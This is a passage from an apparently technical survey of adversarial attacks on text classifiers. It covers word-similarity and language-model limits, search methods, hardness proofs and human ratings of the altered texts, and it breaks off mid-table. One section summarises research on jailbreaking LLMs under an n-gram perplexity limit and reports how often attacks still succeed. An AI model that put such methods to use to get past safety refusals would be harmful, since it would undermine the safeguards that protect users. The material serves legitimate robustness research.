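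Given matched pairs, such as a sentence and the same sentence with an error, the models preferred the grammatical version about 80% of the time. This is only slightly better than 0.75. Human ratings provide stronger support for comparing a text with its original. Within matched pairs, a larger gap in log-probability tended to go with a larger gap in how acceptable people found the two sentences. In English, this relationship weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning.

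Synonym swaps are not ideal pairs in this sense, because a rarer word lowers the probability even if the grammar is perfect. In the first section's example, "rodents" was one-eighth as probable as "mice", so it narrowly failed the 2-nat limit even though "Cats chase rodents" is a normal sentence.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, one of the scores that Hu and colleagues tested, adjusts for how common each word is. It subtracts the logarithm of each word's general frequency from its log-probability in context, then averages over the text. If "rodents" is eight times less likely than "mice" in context and also eight times rarer in general, replacing "mice" with "rodents" does not change the score. The attacks by Kuleshov, Alzantot and Jia used probabilities without this correction, so their limits favour common words over rare ones that fit just as well.

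### Which language model?

A language model trained on film reviews assigns different probabilities to words than one trained on news. Kuleshov and colleagues trained a separate trigram model on the texts for each task, so that its probabilities would reflect how much a text "looks like" a review or a spam message. Such a model learns the genre's vocabulary and its usual mistakes, but its training set may be small. The fake-news task had only about 5,300 training articles, while the restaurant task had 560,000 reviews. Many three-word sequences in a new article would not appear in those 5,300, so the model would have to estimate their probabilities from shorter sequences.

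Alzantot and colleagues used a neural model trained on a billion words of general text, and Jia and colleagues also used a general pre-trained model. A general model is trained on far more text, but it may assign a low probability to the slang in a film review. Comparing the altered text with the original removes much of this problem, because both contain nearly the same slang. The comparison does not help with the replaced word itself, since a model trained mostly on news may give "film" a higher probability than "flick", regardless of which is more natural in the review.

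A neural model can use a long context, but this is impractical in an attack if the model is too slow. Alzantot and colleagues' large neural model was so slow that they gave it only one word on each side of the replacement. Even a trigram model, which is a simple table of counts, uses two words on each side when it scores a whole text. Jia and colleagues chose a faster model, which made their six-word window practical.

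These differences make it risky to copy a threshold from one attack to another. TextAttack's version of the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues keeps their limit of 2 nats but replaces the trigram model with GPT-2. With GPT-2, a swap can affect the probability of every later word, and GPT-2 was trained on general web text rather than restaurant reviews. The same limit may therefore allow different swaps.

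Some later attacks give the language model another job altogether and have it propose the replacement words.

### Why spam was exempt

Kuleshov and colleagues gave two different reasons for switching off the language-model limit for spam. In 2018 they wrote that the model was "no longer useful" for such malformed emails, and in 2021 that the limit was "no longer necessary".

A limit based on a trigram model would be useless for an email full of misspellings and stray symbols. The model has seen few of the email's word sequences before, so a change in probability is a poor guide to whether a swap reads well. The limit would be unnecessary if readers expect spam to be badly written and will not notice a few more odd words. This second reason for leaving out the limit fits a spammer's aims better.

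The exemption fits awkwardly with the reason for comparing texts, which was to let ungrammatical originals stay ungrammatical. Spam should have been a good case for that, but the approach seems to need an original regular enough for the model to score reliably.

Without the limit, the attack produced some strange emails. In one message about loans, "dear homeowner" became "pricey landowner", which uses the wrong sense of "dear". Yet when people rated the writing quality of spam from one to five, the altered emails averaged 2.75 and the originals 2.64, so the extra errors evidently didn't stand out. Kuleshov and colleagues expect such errors to stand out in legal documents and financial news, where they think the limit would have to be very strict.

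### A perplexity ceiling for attacks on chatbots

Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary requests and others contain strings of gibberish, so comparing their success rates has the same flaw as comparing text attacks with different limits.

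Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a ceiling on perplexity as a common limit for all jailbreak attacks. A limit on how far the text may differ from the original request would be hard to apply, because some attacks rewrite the request completely and others add long passages to it.

Their language model is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. They counted pairs of tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and online discussions. The probability of a token w after a token v is

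P(w | v) = (number of times w follows v) / (number of times v occurs).

They add 1 to the count of every pair because a pair that never occurs in the collection would otherwise have probability zero and make the perplexity infinite.

The limit applies to every run of eight tokens in the input. Each run contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, and its perplexity is the seventh root of the product of 1/P over those pairs. Checking short runs keeps an attacker from hiding gibberish in a long text, where the ordinary words around it would lower the perplexity of the whole input.

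Boreiko and colleagues chose the cut-off of 38,276 so that 99.9% of natural text from a held-out part of the collection would pass, so users know roughly how much ordinary writing it will reject. Kuleshov and colleagues had a less clear basis for their limit of 2 nats, which they picked by hand as a reasonable compromise between strong attacks and coherent texts.

The limit is also very loose. Suppose an ordinary pair of tokens has a probability of 1 in 100 and a bizarre pair 1 in a million. A run of seven pairs, four of them bizarre, has a perplexity of about 19,000, which is below the cut-off, and it takes five bizarre pairs to exceed it. So the limit excludes sustained gibberish but would allow "my large brother".

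Boreiko and colleagues give several reasons for using a simple bigram model. A target model's own perplexity would produce a different limit for each target, while the bigram model sets the same limit for all of them. Researchers can also see exactly which pairs make an input improbable. Looking up counts in a table is fast and needs no graphics processor. Finally, a neural language model used as a safeguard against adversarial examples can have adversarial examples of its own.

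The researchers tested five attacks on ten openly available models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests. The limit stopped nearly all the inputs from the two attacks that normally produce gibberish, but this shows only that those attacks' usual outputs fall outside the limit. When the researchers restricted each attack to inputs within the limit, the attacks recovered most of their success. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 89% without the limit and 82% with it, and the averages for the other four fell by at most four percentage points. The effect varied between targets. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% against Llama2-7b, but only from 97% to 96% against the later Llama3.1-8b.

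A stricter cut-off had a larger effect on Llama2-7b. When Boreiko and colleagues set it so that only 95% of natural text would pass, the strongest attack rarely succeeded more than 25% of the time on a sample of 50 requests. However, inputs made under stricter cut-offs still succeeded often against most of the other models they tried. Rejecting one ordinary text in twenty would also be a serious drawback for a service with many users.

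Even at the looser cut-off, the limit rejects many ordinary requests in some other languages. It rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, but 29% of their German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. The collection is officially English-only, so ordinary word sequences in these languages look rare. Yet the limit rejected only 1% of the Russian translations and none of the Chinese or Korean ones, probably because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks those scripts into very small pieces that follow each other more predictably. These low rejection rates don't necessarily mean that the model can recognise natural Russian or Chinese.

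The researchers also compared the bigram model with a neural one, again using 50 requests to Llama2-7b. The strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time with no limit, and 62% of the time under either the bigram limit or a limit based on Llama2-7b's own perplexity, measured over short runs of text. The attack took about 4.5 times as much computation under the neural limit as under the bigram limit. Boreiko and colleagues think the neural limit gives a false sense of security, because the successful inputs still exist and just take more computation to find. That is a good reason to use the bigram model when measuring how vulnerable a model is, though a company defending a live service might still value making attacks slower.

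## How much do the limits shrink the search?

The two limits rule out nearly every text an attacker could write, but a typical film review still has more allowed versions than any computer could check. So whether an attack finds a version that fools the classifier depends on the search method as well as the limits.

### Counting the allowed set

Suppose an attacker can put any of 50,000 words in each position of a ten-word sentence. That gives 50,000¹⁰ possible texts, or about 10⁴⁷. If the attacker may use only the eight nearest neighbours of each original word, every position has nine options, because the attacker can also leave the word alone. The number of texts drops to 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. If a language model then keeps the best four candidates for each position, 5¹⁰ texts remain, about 9.8 million. (Eight neighbours and four survivors are the settings that Alzantot and colleagues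 used.)

Many attacks also cap the number of words that may change. For a text of n words with k candidates for each, a cap of m changed words leaves

Σ C(n, j) · kʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. With ten words, four candidates each and at most two changes, this is 1 + 10 × 4 + 45 × 16 = 761. The 1 is the original text.

| Options at each position | Any number of changes | At most two changes |
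|---|---|---|
| Any of 50,000 words | about 10⁴⁷ | 112 billion |
| The original word or 8 neighbours | 3.5 billion | 2,961 |
| The original word or 4 neighbours | 9.8 million | 761 |

Most of the reduction comes from the word-similarity limit. The language model removes 99.7% of the remaining texts if there is no cap on the number of changed words, but only about three-quarters of them if the cap is two words. In a short sentence with a tight cap, the search is already small, so the main reason to use a language model is to improve the texts.

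Long texts are different, because attacks usually cap the percentage of words they can change. Alzantot and colleagues limited film reviews to 100 words and let their attack change up to 20% of them. If each word had four candidate replacements, there would be about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible texts without the cap and 6 × 10³² with it. Checking all the texts allowed under the cap would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years at a million texts per second.

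### Real reviews

In real texts, some words have many candidate replacements and others have none. With no cap on how many words can change, the number of allowed texts is the product of the number of options at each position, including the original word. Jia and colleagues, who set no such cap, report a median of 10³¹ allowed texts for reviews from IMDB, a film website, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

The median count of 10³¹ is small compared with what eight neighbours per word would give. IMDB reviews average 229 words, so the count would be 9²²⁹, or about 10²¹⁸. A review would have a count of 10³¹ if 32 or 33 of its words had eight neighbours each and the others could not change.

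These counts may not include the language-model limit. Jia and colleagues define the allowed set by a list of permitted words for each position, and their appendix applies the language-model test to that list. Taken literally, this definition means the counts include the limit. But they don't say so when they give the counts, and they trained their classifiers on the larger set without it. If they counted that larger set, the numbers under both limits are lower. We can't tell from the figures which set they counted, because 10³¹ could equally come from about 44 words with four candidates each.

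Even before the language model is applied, 24,389 of the 50,000 words that Jia and colleagues considered had no other word within the distance threshold. This is nearly half the vocabulary, but probably a smaller share of the words in a typical review, since common words tend to have more near-synonyms. Alzantot and colleagues also barred their attack from changing common articles and prepositions.

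A classifier could resist every allowed alteration by relying only on words that the attacker cannot change. These include words outside the embedding's vocabulary, which have no neighbours by definition. Jia and colleagues deleted such words from the reviews before classification, because they did not regard relying on them as a valid way to become robust in general. A classifier could still rely on words that are in the vocabulary but have no neighbours, which the attack can't change even though a person could easily rephrase them.

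### Fixed and moving limits

These counts assume that every limit is fixed, meaning that it compares the altered text with the original. A moving limit compares each new version with the one just before it. According to TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, every limit in the library must have a setting that switches between the two.

In the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the limits move with each substitution, so the meaning can drift. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and picked words at random, favouring those with many neighbours, so it could change the same word more than once. A minimum cosine of 0.75 allows an angle of up to 41 degrees per step. Counter-fitting is meant to put antonyms 90 degrees apart, so reaching an antonym would take at least three steps, with suitable words in between. With a minimum cosine of 0.875, it would take at least four.

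Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbouring words connect a large part of the vocabulary. They asked whether treating neighbouring words as the same word could make a classifier safe. To be consistent, the classifier would also have to merge neighbours of neighbours, and so on. This put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group. The group included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible", so a classifier that could not tell its words apart would be useless for reviews.

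With a moving limit, the distance threshold alone does not prevent an attack from changing "good" to "bad" in several steps, because every step satisfies it. The other limits might still stop it. One word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true, so some substitutions work in only one direction, and the language model would block others.

Moving limits also make the allowed set hard to define, because it depends on the order of the swaps. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues combines two altered texts by taking each word at random from one of them, and their published procedure does not check the result against either limit. With the fixed limits that Jia and colleagues used, every combination of permitted words is allowed.

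TextAttack's version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues sets both limits to moving but forbids changing the same word twice. The moving limit on word distance therefore works the same as a fixed one, because any word the attack can still change is the original word. The language-model limit still moves, because the surrounding words may have changed.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its attack paraphrases whole sentences, then replaces single words, measuring the word limits from the paraphrased text. The wording can therefore drift once, between the two stages, but not at every swap.

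### Why a tighter limit cannot make the worst case worse

Let A(γ) be the set of texts x′ that satisfy c(x, x′) ≤ γ, where c measures the change from the original x. If γ₁ is smaller than γ₂, any text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second, so A(γ₁) is a subset of A(γ₂). Let L(x′) be the classifier's loss, a number that is larger when its answer is worse. The largest loss in a set is at least as large as the largest loss in any subset, so

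max L over A(γ₁) ≤ max L over A(γ₂).

If A(γ₁) contains a text that fools the classifier, so does A(γ₂). Tightening a limit therefore can't raise the success rate of an attacker with a perfect search, as long as the classifier and the other limits stay the same. It also follows that if no text in A(γ₂) fools the classifier, none in A(γ₁) does. Jia and colleagues relied on this when they trained classifiers to resist every neighbour and applied the language-model limit only in testing.

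The argument also holds for a moving threshold, because a looser threshold permits every step that a tighter one does. It can fail for a limit based on ranking. Suppose five candidates pass the distance threshold and the language model keeps the best four. If a tighter threshold removes the top candidate, the language model keeps the fifth instead. The attacker can then use a word that was previously forbidden, and it may be the one that fools the classifier.

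The argument also can't be used to rank limits of different kinds. Thresholds in two different embeddings may each allow some words that the other rejects. In that case, neither set of allowed words is a subset of the other, even if one is much smaller.

### Fewer adversarial texts or a weaker search?

Real attacks check only a small part of a large allowed set. Let e be the share of correctly classified texts that have at least one adversarial version in the allowed set, and let h be the share of those for which the search finds one. The measured success rate is e × h. Tightening a threshold cannot raise e, but it can raise or lower h.

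Suppose a tighter limit cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 45%. Half of the vulnerable texts may no longer be vulnerable, which would make the classifier safer. But all the vulnerable texts may still be vulnerable if the limit has removed only the adversarial versions that were easy to find, leaving combinations of swaps that the search rarely tries. A better search would then undo the apparent improvement.

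When the set of allowed texts is small enough, researchers can separate the two by checking every text in it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small neural networks that classified film-review sentences and news articles. They compared the results with those of HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses the classifier's gradients to estimate which changes would most increase its error.

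| Allowed changes | Largest allowed set | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every text is checked | Share of vulnerable texts HotFlip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms, film reviews | 5,136 | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 90% |
| Up to 2 typos, news | 260,282 | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 58% |
| Up to 3 typos, film reviews | 1,436,026 | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |

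The last column is calculated from the accuracies. In the first row, for example, HotFlip lowered accuracy by 13.5 of a possible 15 percentage points. It missed far more in the two larger sets, but set size can't be the only reason, because it found a slightly larger share in the largest set than in the middle one. The rows also use different classifiers.

HotFlip missed some simple changes, such as replacing "provides" with "gives" in "hollywood too rarely provides", which changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative. It did worst against a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on HotFlip's typos. HotFlip lowered that classifier's accuracy on film reviews only from 79.0% to 74.9%, but checking every text lowered it to 25.8%. HotFlip had therefore found about 8% of the vulnerable texts.

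Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) provide a cleaner comparison in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, because they tested one classifier under nested limits. The attacker could replace up to two words with synonyms and duplicate up to two words. Accuracy was 55.8% against HotFlip and 47.9% when they checked every text the rules allowed. They then also let the attacker delete up to two very common words, such as "the". Accuracy barely changed against HotFlip, at 54.8%, but fell to 42.4% when they checked every allowed text.

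If someone tightened the limits by banning deletions, accuracy measured with HotFlip would rise by 1 point, although the real gain would be 5.5 points. The search finds a larger share of the vulnerable texts in the smaller set, 77% instead of 69%, which hides most of the benefit. An imperfect search can therefore understate the effect of a tighter limit as well as exaggerate it.

Most film reviews have too many allowed variants to check them all. For one of their classifiers, which they had trained on randomly altered reviews, Jia and colleagues could only establish that the true accuracy under attack was between 0.3% and 35.2%. The lower figure is the accuracy they could guarantee with a method that bounds the classifier's output over all allowed variants, and the upper figure is the accuracy that remained after a search for adversarial texts.

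A second search under the same limits can reveal some adversarial texts that the first one missed. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, which keeps and combines many altered texts at once, succeeded on 97% of film reviews. A simple greedy search succeeded on 52%, so it must have missed adversarial texts for at least 45% of the reviews.

Small allowed sets can still contain many adversarial texts. Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences the attack could alter averaged nine words, and a cap of 25% allows two changes in a sentence of that length. With four candidates per word and one replacement per position, there are at most 613 allowed texts, yet the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

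### Why the search is hard

The search is hard because words interact in the classifier. If the classifier added up a separate score for each word, an attacker could pick the best replacement at each position without comparing whole texts. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes the search as intractable because the number of texts grows exponentially with length, but that growth alone does not make it hard.

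Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best allowed text is NP-hard in general. A fast method for solving every case would therefore also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No such method is known. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up exactly to a target. Take the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the target 15. Build a four-word text in which each word's vector contains one of the numbers, and give each word one possible replacement, whose vector is zero. Replacing a word thus removes its number from the total. Let the classifier give the wrong label a higher score the closer the total is to 15. The best possible score requires a total of exactly 15, so an attack that always found the best text would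 also solve the subset-sum problem. (The formula printed in the proof maximises the distance from the target, but the argument needs the minimum.)

The example also shows how a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, can fail. The numbers initially add up to 28. Replacing the 12 brings the total to 16, closer to the target of 15 than any other single change would. Every further replacement moves the total away from 15, so the search stops. The solution is to replace the 5 and the 8 and keep the 12.

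NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all classifiers and texts, so it doesn't show that a particular review classifier is difficult to attack. It also depends on how many words the attacker may change. With a cap of two changed words and four candidate replacements per word, a 200-word review has 319,201 allowed texts, and a program can check them all. The problem becomes hard when the cap grows with the length of the text, as a percentage cap does.

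### When a greedy search is good enough

Lei and colleagues also identified when a greedy search comes close to the best result. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in S. Adding a position never lowers f, because the attacker may leave that word unchanged. The further condition is that f is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns: adding a position raises f at least as much when S is small as after S has grown.

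If f is submodular and never negative, a greedy search that chooses m positions reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with m positions. If the current score is g below the best, adding all m positions from the best set would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least g, so at least one of them gains g/m or more. The greedy search chooses a position at least that good, which leaves a gap of at most (1 − 1/m)g. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ times its original size, and this factor is below 1/e, or about 0.37.

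Lei and colleagues prove the condition only for two very simple kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no replacement may lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word, with a single number as its memory. Its weights must be positive and its activation function concave, which excludes the common ReLU function. Their experiments used larger networks, including a recurrent one with 512 memory units, to which the second proof does not apply.

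Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the score, not the attack success rate. Suppose the wrong label starts with a score near 0 and wins once it reaches 0.5. If the best allowed text would score 0.75, the greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 0.47, so it could miss an adversarial text that exists. The search must also calculate f(S), which may require trying many combinations of replacements at the chosen positions. A faster search that fixes each replacement as it goes does not automatically have the same guarantee.

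## How well did the first attacks under these limits work?

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) describes one of the earliest attacks under both limits. The attack used a greedy search, which can miss adversarial texts, but it still cut a classifier's accuracy on restaurant reviews from 95.3% to 24.0%. Three other groups tested attacks with word-similarity limits that year, with success rates from 2% to 97%.

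### Greedy synonym swaps

The attack by Kuleshov and colleagues replaced one word at a time. At each step it tried every permitted replacement for every word and kept the one that most raised the classifier's score for the wrong label. It stopped once this score reached 0.7, or after replacing half the words without reaching it. The candidates were each word's 15 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, and reviews and news articles also had to stay within the 2-nat language-model limit. The researchers picked all these settings by hand.

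They attacked four classifiers: a naive Bayes model, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order; an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network; and two convolutional networks (CNNs), one that reads words and one that reads single characters. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews. The last column comes from a revised version of the attack that Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2021.

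| Classifier | Original reviews | Random swaps | 2018 attack | 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.8% | 9.0% | 44.5% |
| LSTM | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| Word-level CNN | 94.9% | 94.7% | 39.0% | 34.5% |
| Character-level CNN | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.0% | 49.8% |

For the random swaps, the program chose a permitted replacement at random instead of the most damaging one. Accuracy hardly changed, so most synonyms don't confuse these classifiers, and the attack works by finding the few that do.

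Results on the other tasks varied widely. On news articles, accuracy after the 2018 attack was 71% for the word-level CNN and 11% for the character-level CNN, which was the most robust of the four models on reviews. On spam, where the attack had no language-model limit, accuracy after the attack ranged from 15% for Naive Bayes to 64.5% for the word-level CNN.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a classifier's answer. One short review complained that a burrito "was garbage" and that "roberto's is not that great". The attack changed "garbage" to "junk" and "roberto" to "enrico", and Naive Bayes's estimated probability that the review was negative fell from 90% to 18%.

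Kuleshov and colleagues blame chance patterns in the training data for much of this. If a neutral word is expected to appear about 20 times in the positive training reviews and 20 times in the negative ones, the logarithm of the ratio of its actual counts has a standard deviation of about √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. The word appears at least twice as often in positive reviews when this logarithm is at least 0.69, or 2.2 standard deviations above zero, which has a probability of about 1.4%. With 10,000 such words, about 140 would look like signs of a good review by chance. A classifier learns these accidents along with the real patterns, and an attacker who can choose among 15 neighbours for every word has many chances to find such a word.

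The 2021 attack used 20 neighbours instead of 15, required each replacement to be the same part of speech, and aimed for a wrong-label score of 0.9. It changed about 10% of the words on average. Naive Bayes had been the easiest of the four classifiers to fool in 2018, but under the new settings it was harder to fool than the LSTM and the word-level CNN. The choice of limits can therefore affect which classifier looks most robust. The part-of-speech rule is the most likely reason that Naive Bayes did better, since extra neighbours give an attack more options, but the researchers did not test the changes separately.

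Some of the published figures also conflict. The 2021 paper gives the LSTM's after-attack accuracy on Yelp as 33.2% in its main results and 5.9% in a comparison of search methods. The 2018 paper gives 24% in one place and 17% in another. All of these figures show a large drop in accuracy, but its exact size is uncertain.

An attacker who cannot query the target classifier might alter texts to fool a different one and hope that they also fool the target. In 2018, reviews altered to fool the LSTM reduced the word-level CNN's accuracy to 64% and the character-level CNN's to 83%. The 2021 attack transferred less well, leaving the word-level CNN at 85% and the character-level CNN at 91%.

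The 2021 paper's comparison of attacks with one or both limits removed, described earlier, includes no success rates or ratings. The researchers write that all the versions attacked strongly and that they could judge similarity to the original only qualitatively. Their one side-by-side example suggests that the limits force an attacker to change more words. The unrestricted attack reversed the label of a bar review with three swaps, including "quibble" for "not". The attack with both limits needed ten, such as "pick" for "choose" and "fantastic" for "great".

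### A genetic search

Alzantot and colleagues wanted an attack that needed only the classifier's outputs and changed few words. Its basic step, described earlier, picks a word at random and replaces it with whichever of up to four permitted candidates most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

A genetic algorithm builds on this step by keeping many altered versions of a text and combining the better ones. The attack first applies the basic step to the original 60 times, producing 60 versions with one swap each. If the classifier mislabels the version with the highest score for the wrong label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it keeps that version unchanged and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it draws two parents, favouring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic step again. It repeats this for up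 to 20 generations.

The previous section's example shows why combining texts can help. The greedy search got stuck because it replaced the 12 first, when the solution was to replace the 5 and the 8. A population of 60 would probably include one text without the 5 and another without the 8. If those two become parents, their child may lack both, which gives exactly the target of 15.

The basic step tests up to four candidates, so a generation needs up to about 240 queries and a full run up to about 5,000. A successful attack on a film review took 43.5 seconds on average.

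Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. It succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that used the same replacement step succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words.

The second test used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the hypothesis, and it had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. It succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs and changed 23% of the words, or about two words in a typical hypothesis of nine. The greedy search never succeeded on sentences this short.

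Some of these swaps preserved the meaning. The premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails "A runner wants to head for the finish line", and the classifier labeled the pair correctly until the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence. It then chose "contradiction" with only 43% confidence, the highest score of the three labels. Another successful attack changed "signs of protest" to "signals of protest", which uses the wrong sense of "signs". It is debatable whether a premise about protesters with signs still entails the new sentence, and the researchers did not ask readers to label any SNLI examples.

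### Paraphrasing sentences first

Unlike one-for-one word swaps, a paraphrase can change a sentence's length and word order. Lei and colleagues therefore paraphrased whole sentences first and swapped single words only if the paraphrases did not change the classifier's prediction.

The attack first used an existing paraphrasing model to produce up to 15 versions of each sentence. A version had to score at least 0.75 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The attack could replace 20% of the sentences in a review or news article and 60% in an email. It could then swap up to 20% of the words. To choose them, it used the classifier's gradients to find the five words with the most influence on the answer, then tried combinations of replacements for all five.

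The limits resemble those of Kuleshov and colleagues, with 15 neighbours and 2 nats, but are looser. The neighbours come from Paragram vectors without counter-fitting. The procedure tests each word swap separately against the paraphrased text, so the 2-nat limit applies to each swap, not to the total. It applies no language-model limit to the paraphrased sentences.

For comparison, Lei and colleagues also ran the older greedy attack with their own word candidates, keeping its original limit of changing at most 50% of the words. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack.

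| Texts | Classifier | Originals | Greedy swaps, up to 50% of words | Paraphrases, then swaps of up to 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Word-level CNN | 93.1% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
| News | LSTM | 93.3% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Spam | Word-level CNN | 99.1% | 63.5% | 48.6% |
| Spam | LSTM | 99.7% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | Word-level CNN | 93.6% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | LSTM | 96.4% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

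The new attack did more damage in every row except the last. Lei and colleagues conclude that it reverses more answers with fewer word changes, but their 20% cap applies only to the swaps in the second stage. A single paraphrase may change most of the words in a sentence, so the total share of words changed could be well above 20%.

The researchers' gradient-guided search also improved the attack. Without paraphrases, and with swaps capped at 20% of words, it succeeded on 56% of restaurant reviews against the word-level CNN, compared with 45% for the older greedy search. The accuracies in the table imply a success rate of about 75% when paraphrases are included. The corresponding rates on news are 28% for the greedy search, 45% for the gradient-guided search and 62% with paraphrases as well.

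Part of the gain from the new search may come from random variation in the target classifier's scores. Unusually, the classifier ignored a random 5% of its units each time it classified a text, so its scores for the same text varied slightly. This variation can hide the effect of a single swap more easily than the combined effect of five, which puts a search that judges one swap at a time at a disadvantage.

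### Strict word rules

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack designed mainly to change single characters. In the main test, it fooled a character-level classifier more than 90% of the time by altering up to 10% of the characters in a news article. Ebrahimi and colleagues also adapted the attack to change whole words. They considered limits on meaning necessary for this version, because readers can usually still understand a word with a typo, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes the meaning of the text.

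A replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and be the same part of speech. The attack could not change very common words such as "the" or replace a word with another form of the same word. This last rule would have blocked the change from "film" to "films" in the first section.

Under these rules, the attack found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps among film-review sentences, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier, a word-level CNN, had labelled correctly. The attack was white-box, so limited access to the classifier cannot explain the low number.

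In several of the examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues print, the swap made a positive word stronger in an unfavourable review. One critic called "Enigma" a "good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier. A reader would still understand that sentence easily. But the rules also allowed some awkward swaps. In another review, an actor who "exudes none of the charm" became one who "infuses none of the charm".

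### What readers made of the altered texts

For each task, Kuleshov and colleagues took 100 random test texts and versions of them altered to fool the LSTM, and had five crowd workers label each one. On the altered texts, the share of correct labels fell from 93% to 87% for restaurant reviews and from 64% to 58% for news, but rose from 87% to 93% for spam. With 100 texts per task, these six-point differences could easily be chance. The LSTM's accuracy on reviews fell by 71 points, so most of its new mistakes must have been on reviews whose sentiment people could still recognise.

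The attacks could still change a review's details. In one complaint about a Thai restaurant, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food" and "chewy" meat became "succulent". The reviewer's disappointment remains clear from the rest of the text.

The ratings of writing quality are harder to interpret. On a scale from one (probably written by a machine) to five (probably written by a person), altered restaurant reviews averaged 2.38 and the originals 2.37. Altering news articles lowered their average from 2.72 to 2.47. People had written all the original reviews, yet these scored below the middle of the scale. The examples printed in the paper are all in lower case, with spaces before punctuation and "oov" in place of words outside the classifier's vocabulary. If the raters saw the reviews in this form, even an unaltered review looked machine-written, and a few odd synonyms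 could hardly have lowered its score.

The 2021 paper repeats these label and quality figures exactly, although its attack had changed, so they probably describe the older texts. It adds similarity ratings for 500 pairs of reviews and 500 pairs of news articles, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (identical). The ratings average 3.5 for reviews and 3.4 for news, and about one pair in five scored 1 or 2. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a real reader would not have the original to compare, so a low-scoring text might still read well on its own. Of the review pairs, 53 received a 1, which is strange for texts that shared about nine words in ten, so some raters may not have been paying attention.

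The 20 volunteers recruited by Alzantot and colleagues labelled 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They did not label unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches the attack caused. Reducing the attack's 97% success rate by the full 7.7% would still leave about 90%.

The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from their originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, which seems generous for a score about 40% of the way from "very similar" to "very different". Raters in a later study by Morris and colleagues were less favourable.

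Lei and colleagues showed five people 60 texts, half of them altered. If the texts were divided evenly among the three tasks, each task had ten altered texts. The majority's label was correct for every restaurant review and for 80% of the emails, whether altered or not. For news, accuracy fell from 70% on the originals to 50% on the altered texts, a difference of two texts if there were ten of each. The raters also scored how likely it was that a person had written each text, giving altered restaurant reviews 2.10 out of 5 and the originals 1.93. So these raters, too, were unconvinced by genuine reviews. The study is too small to establish that the altered texts were as good as the originals.

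Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only the character changes on people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. They collected no ratings for the 41 texts with swapped words.

### Why the success rates cannot be compared

The next table shows one result from each attack. The success rates for the two attacks on restaurant reviews are calculated from the classifier's accuracy before and after each attack.

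| Attack | Texts and classifier | Word limit | Language-model limit | Cap on changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy swaps (2018) | Restaurant reviews, LSTM | 15 neighbours | 2 nats for the whole text | 50% of words | 75% |
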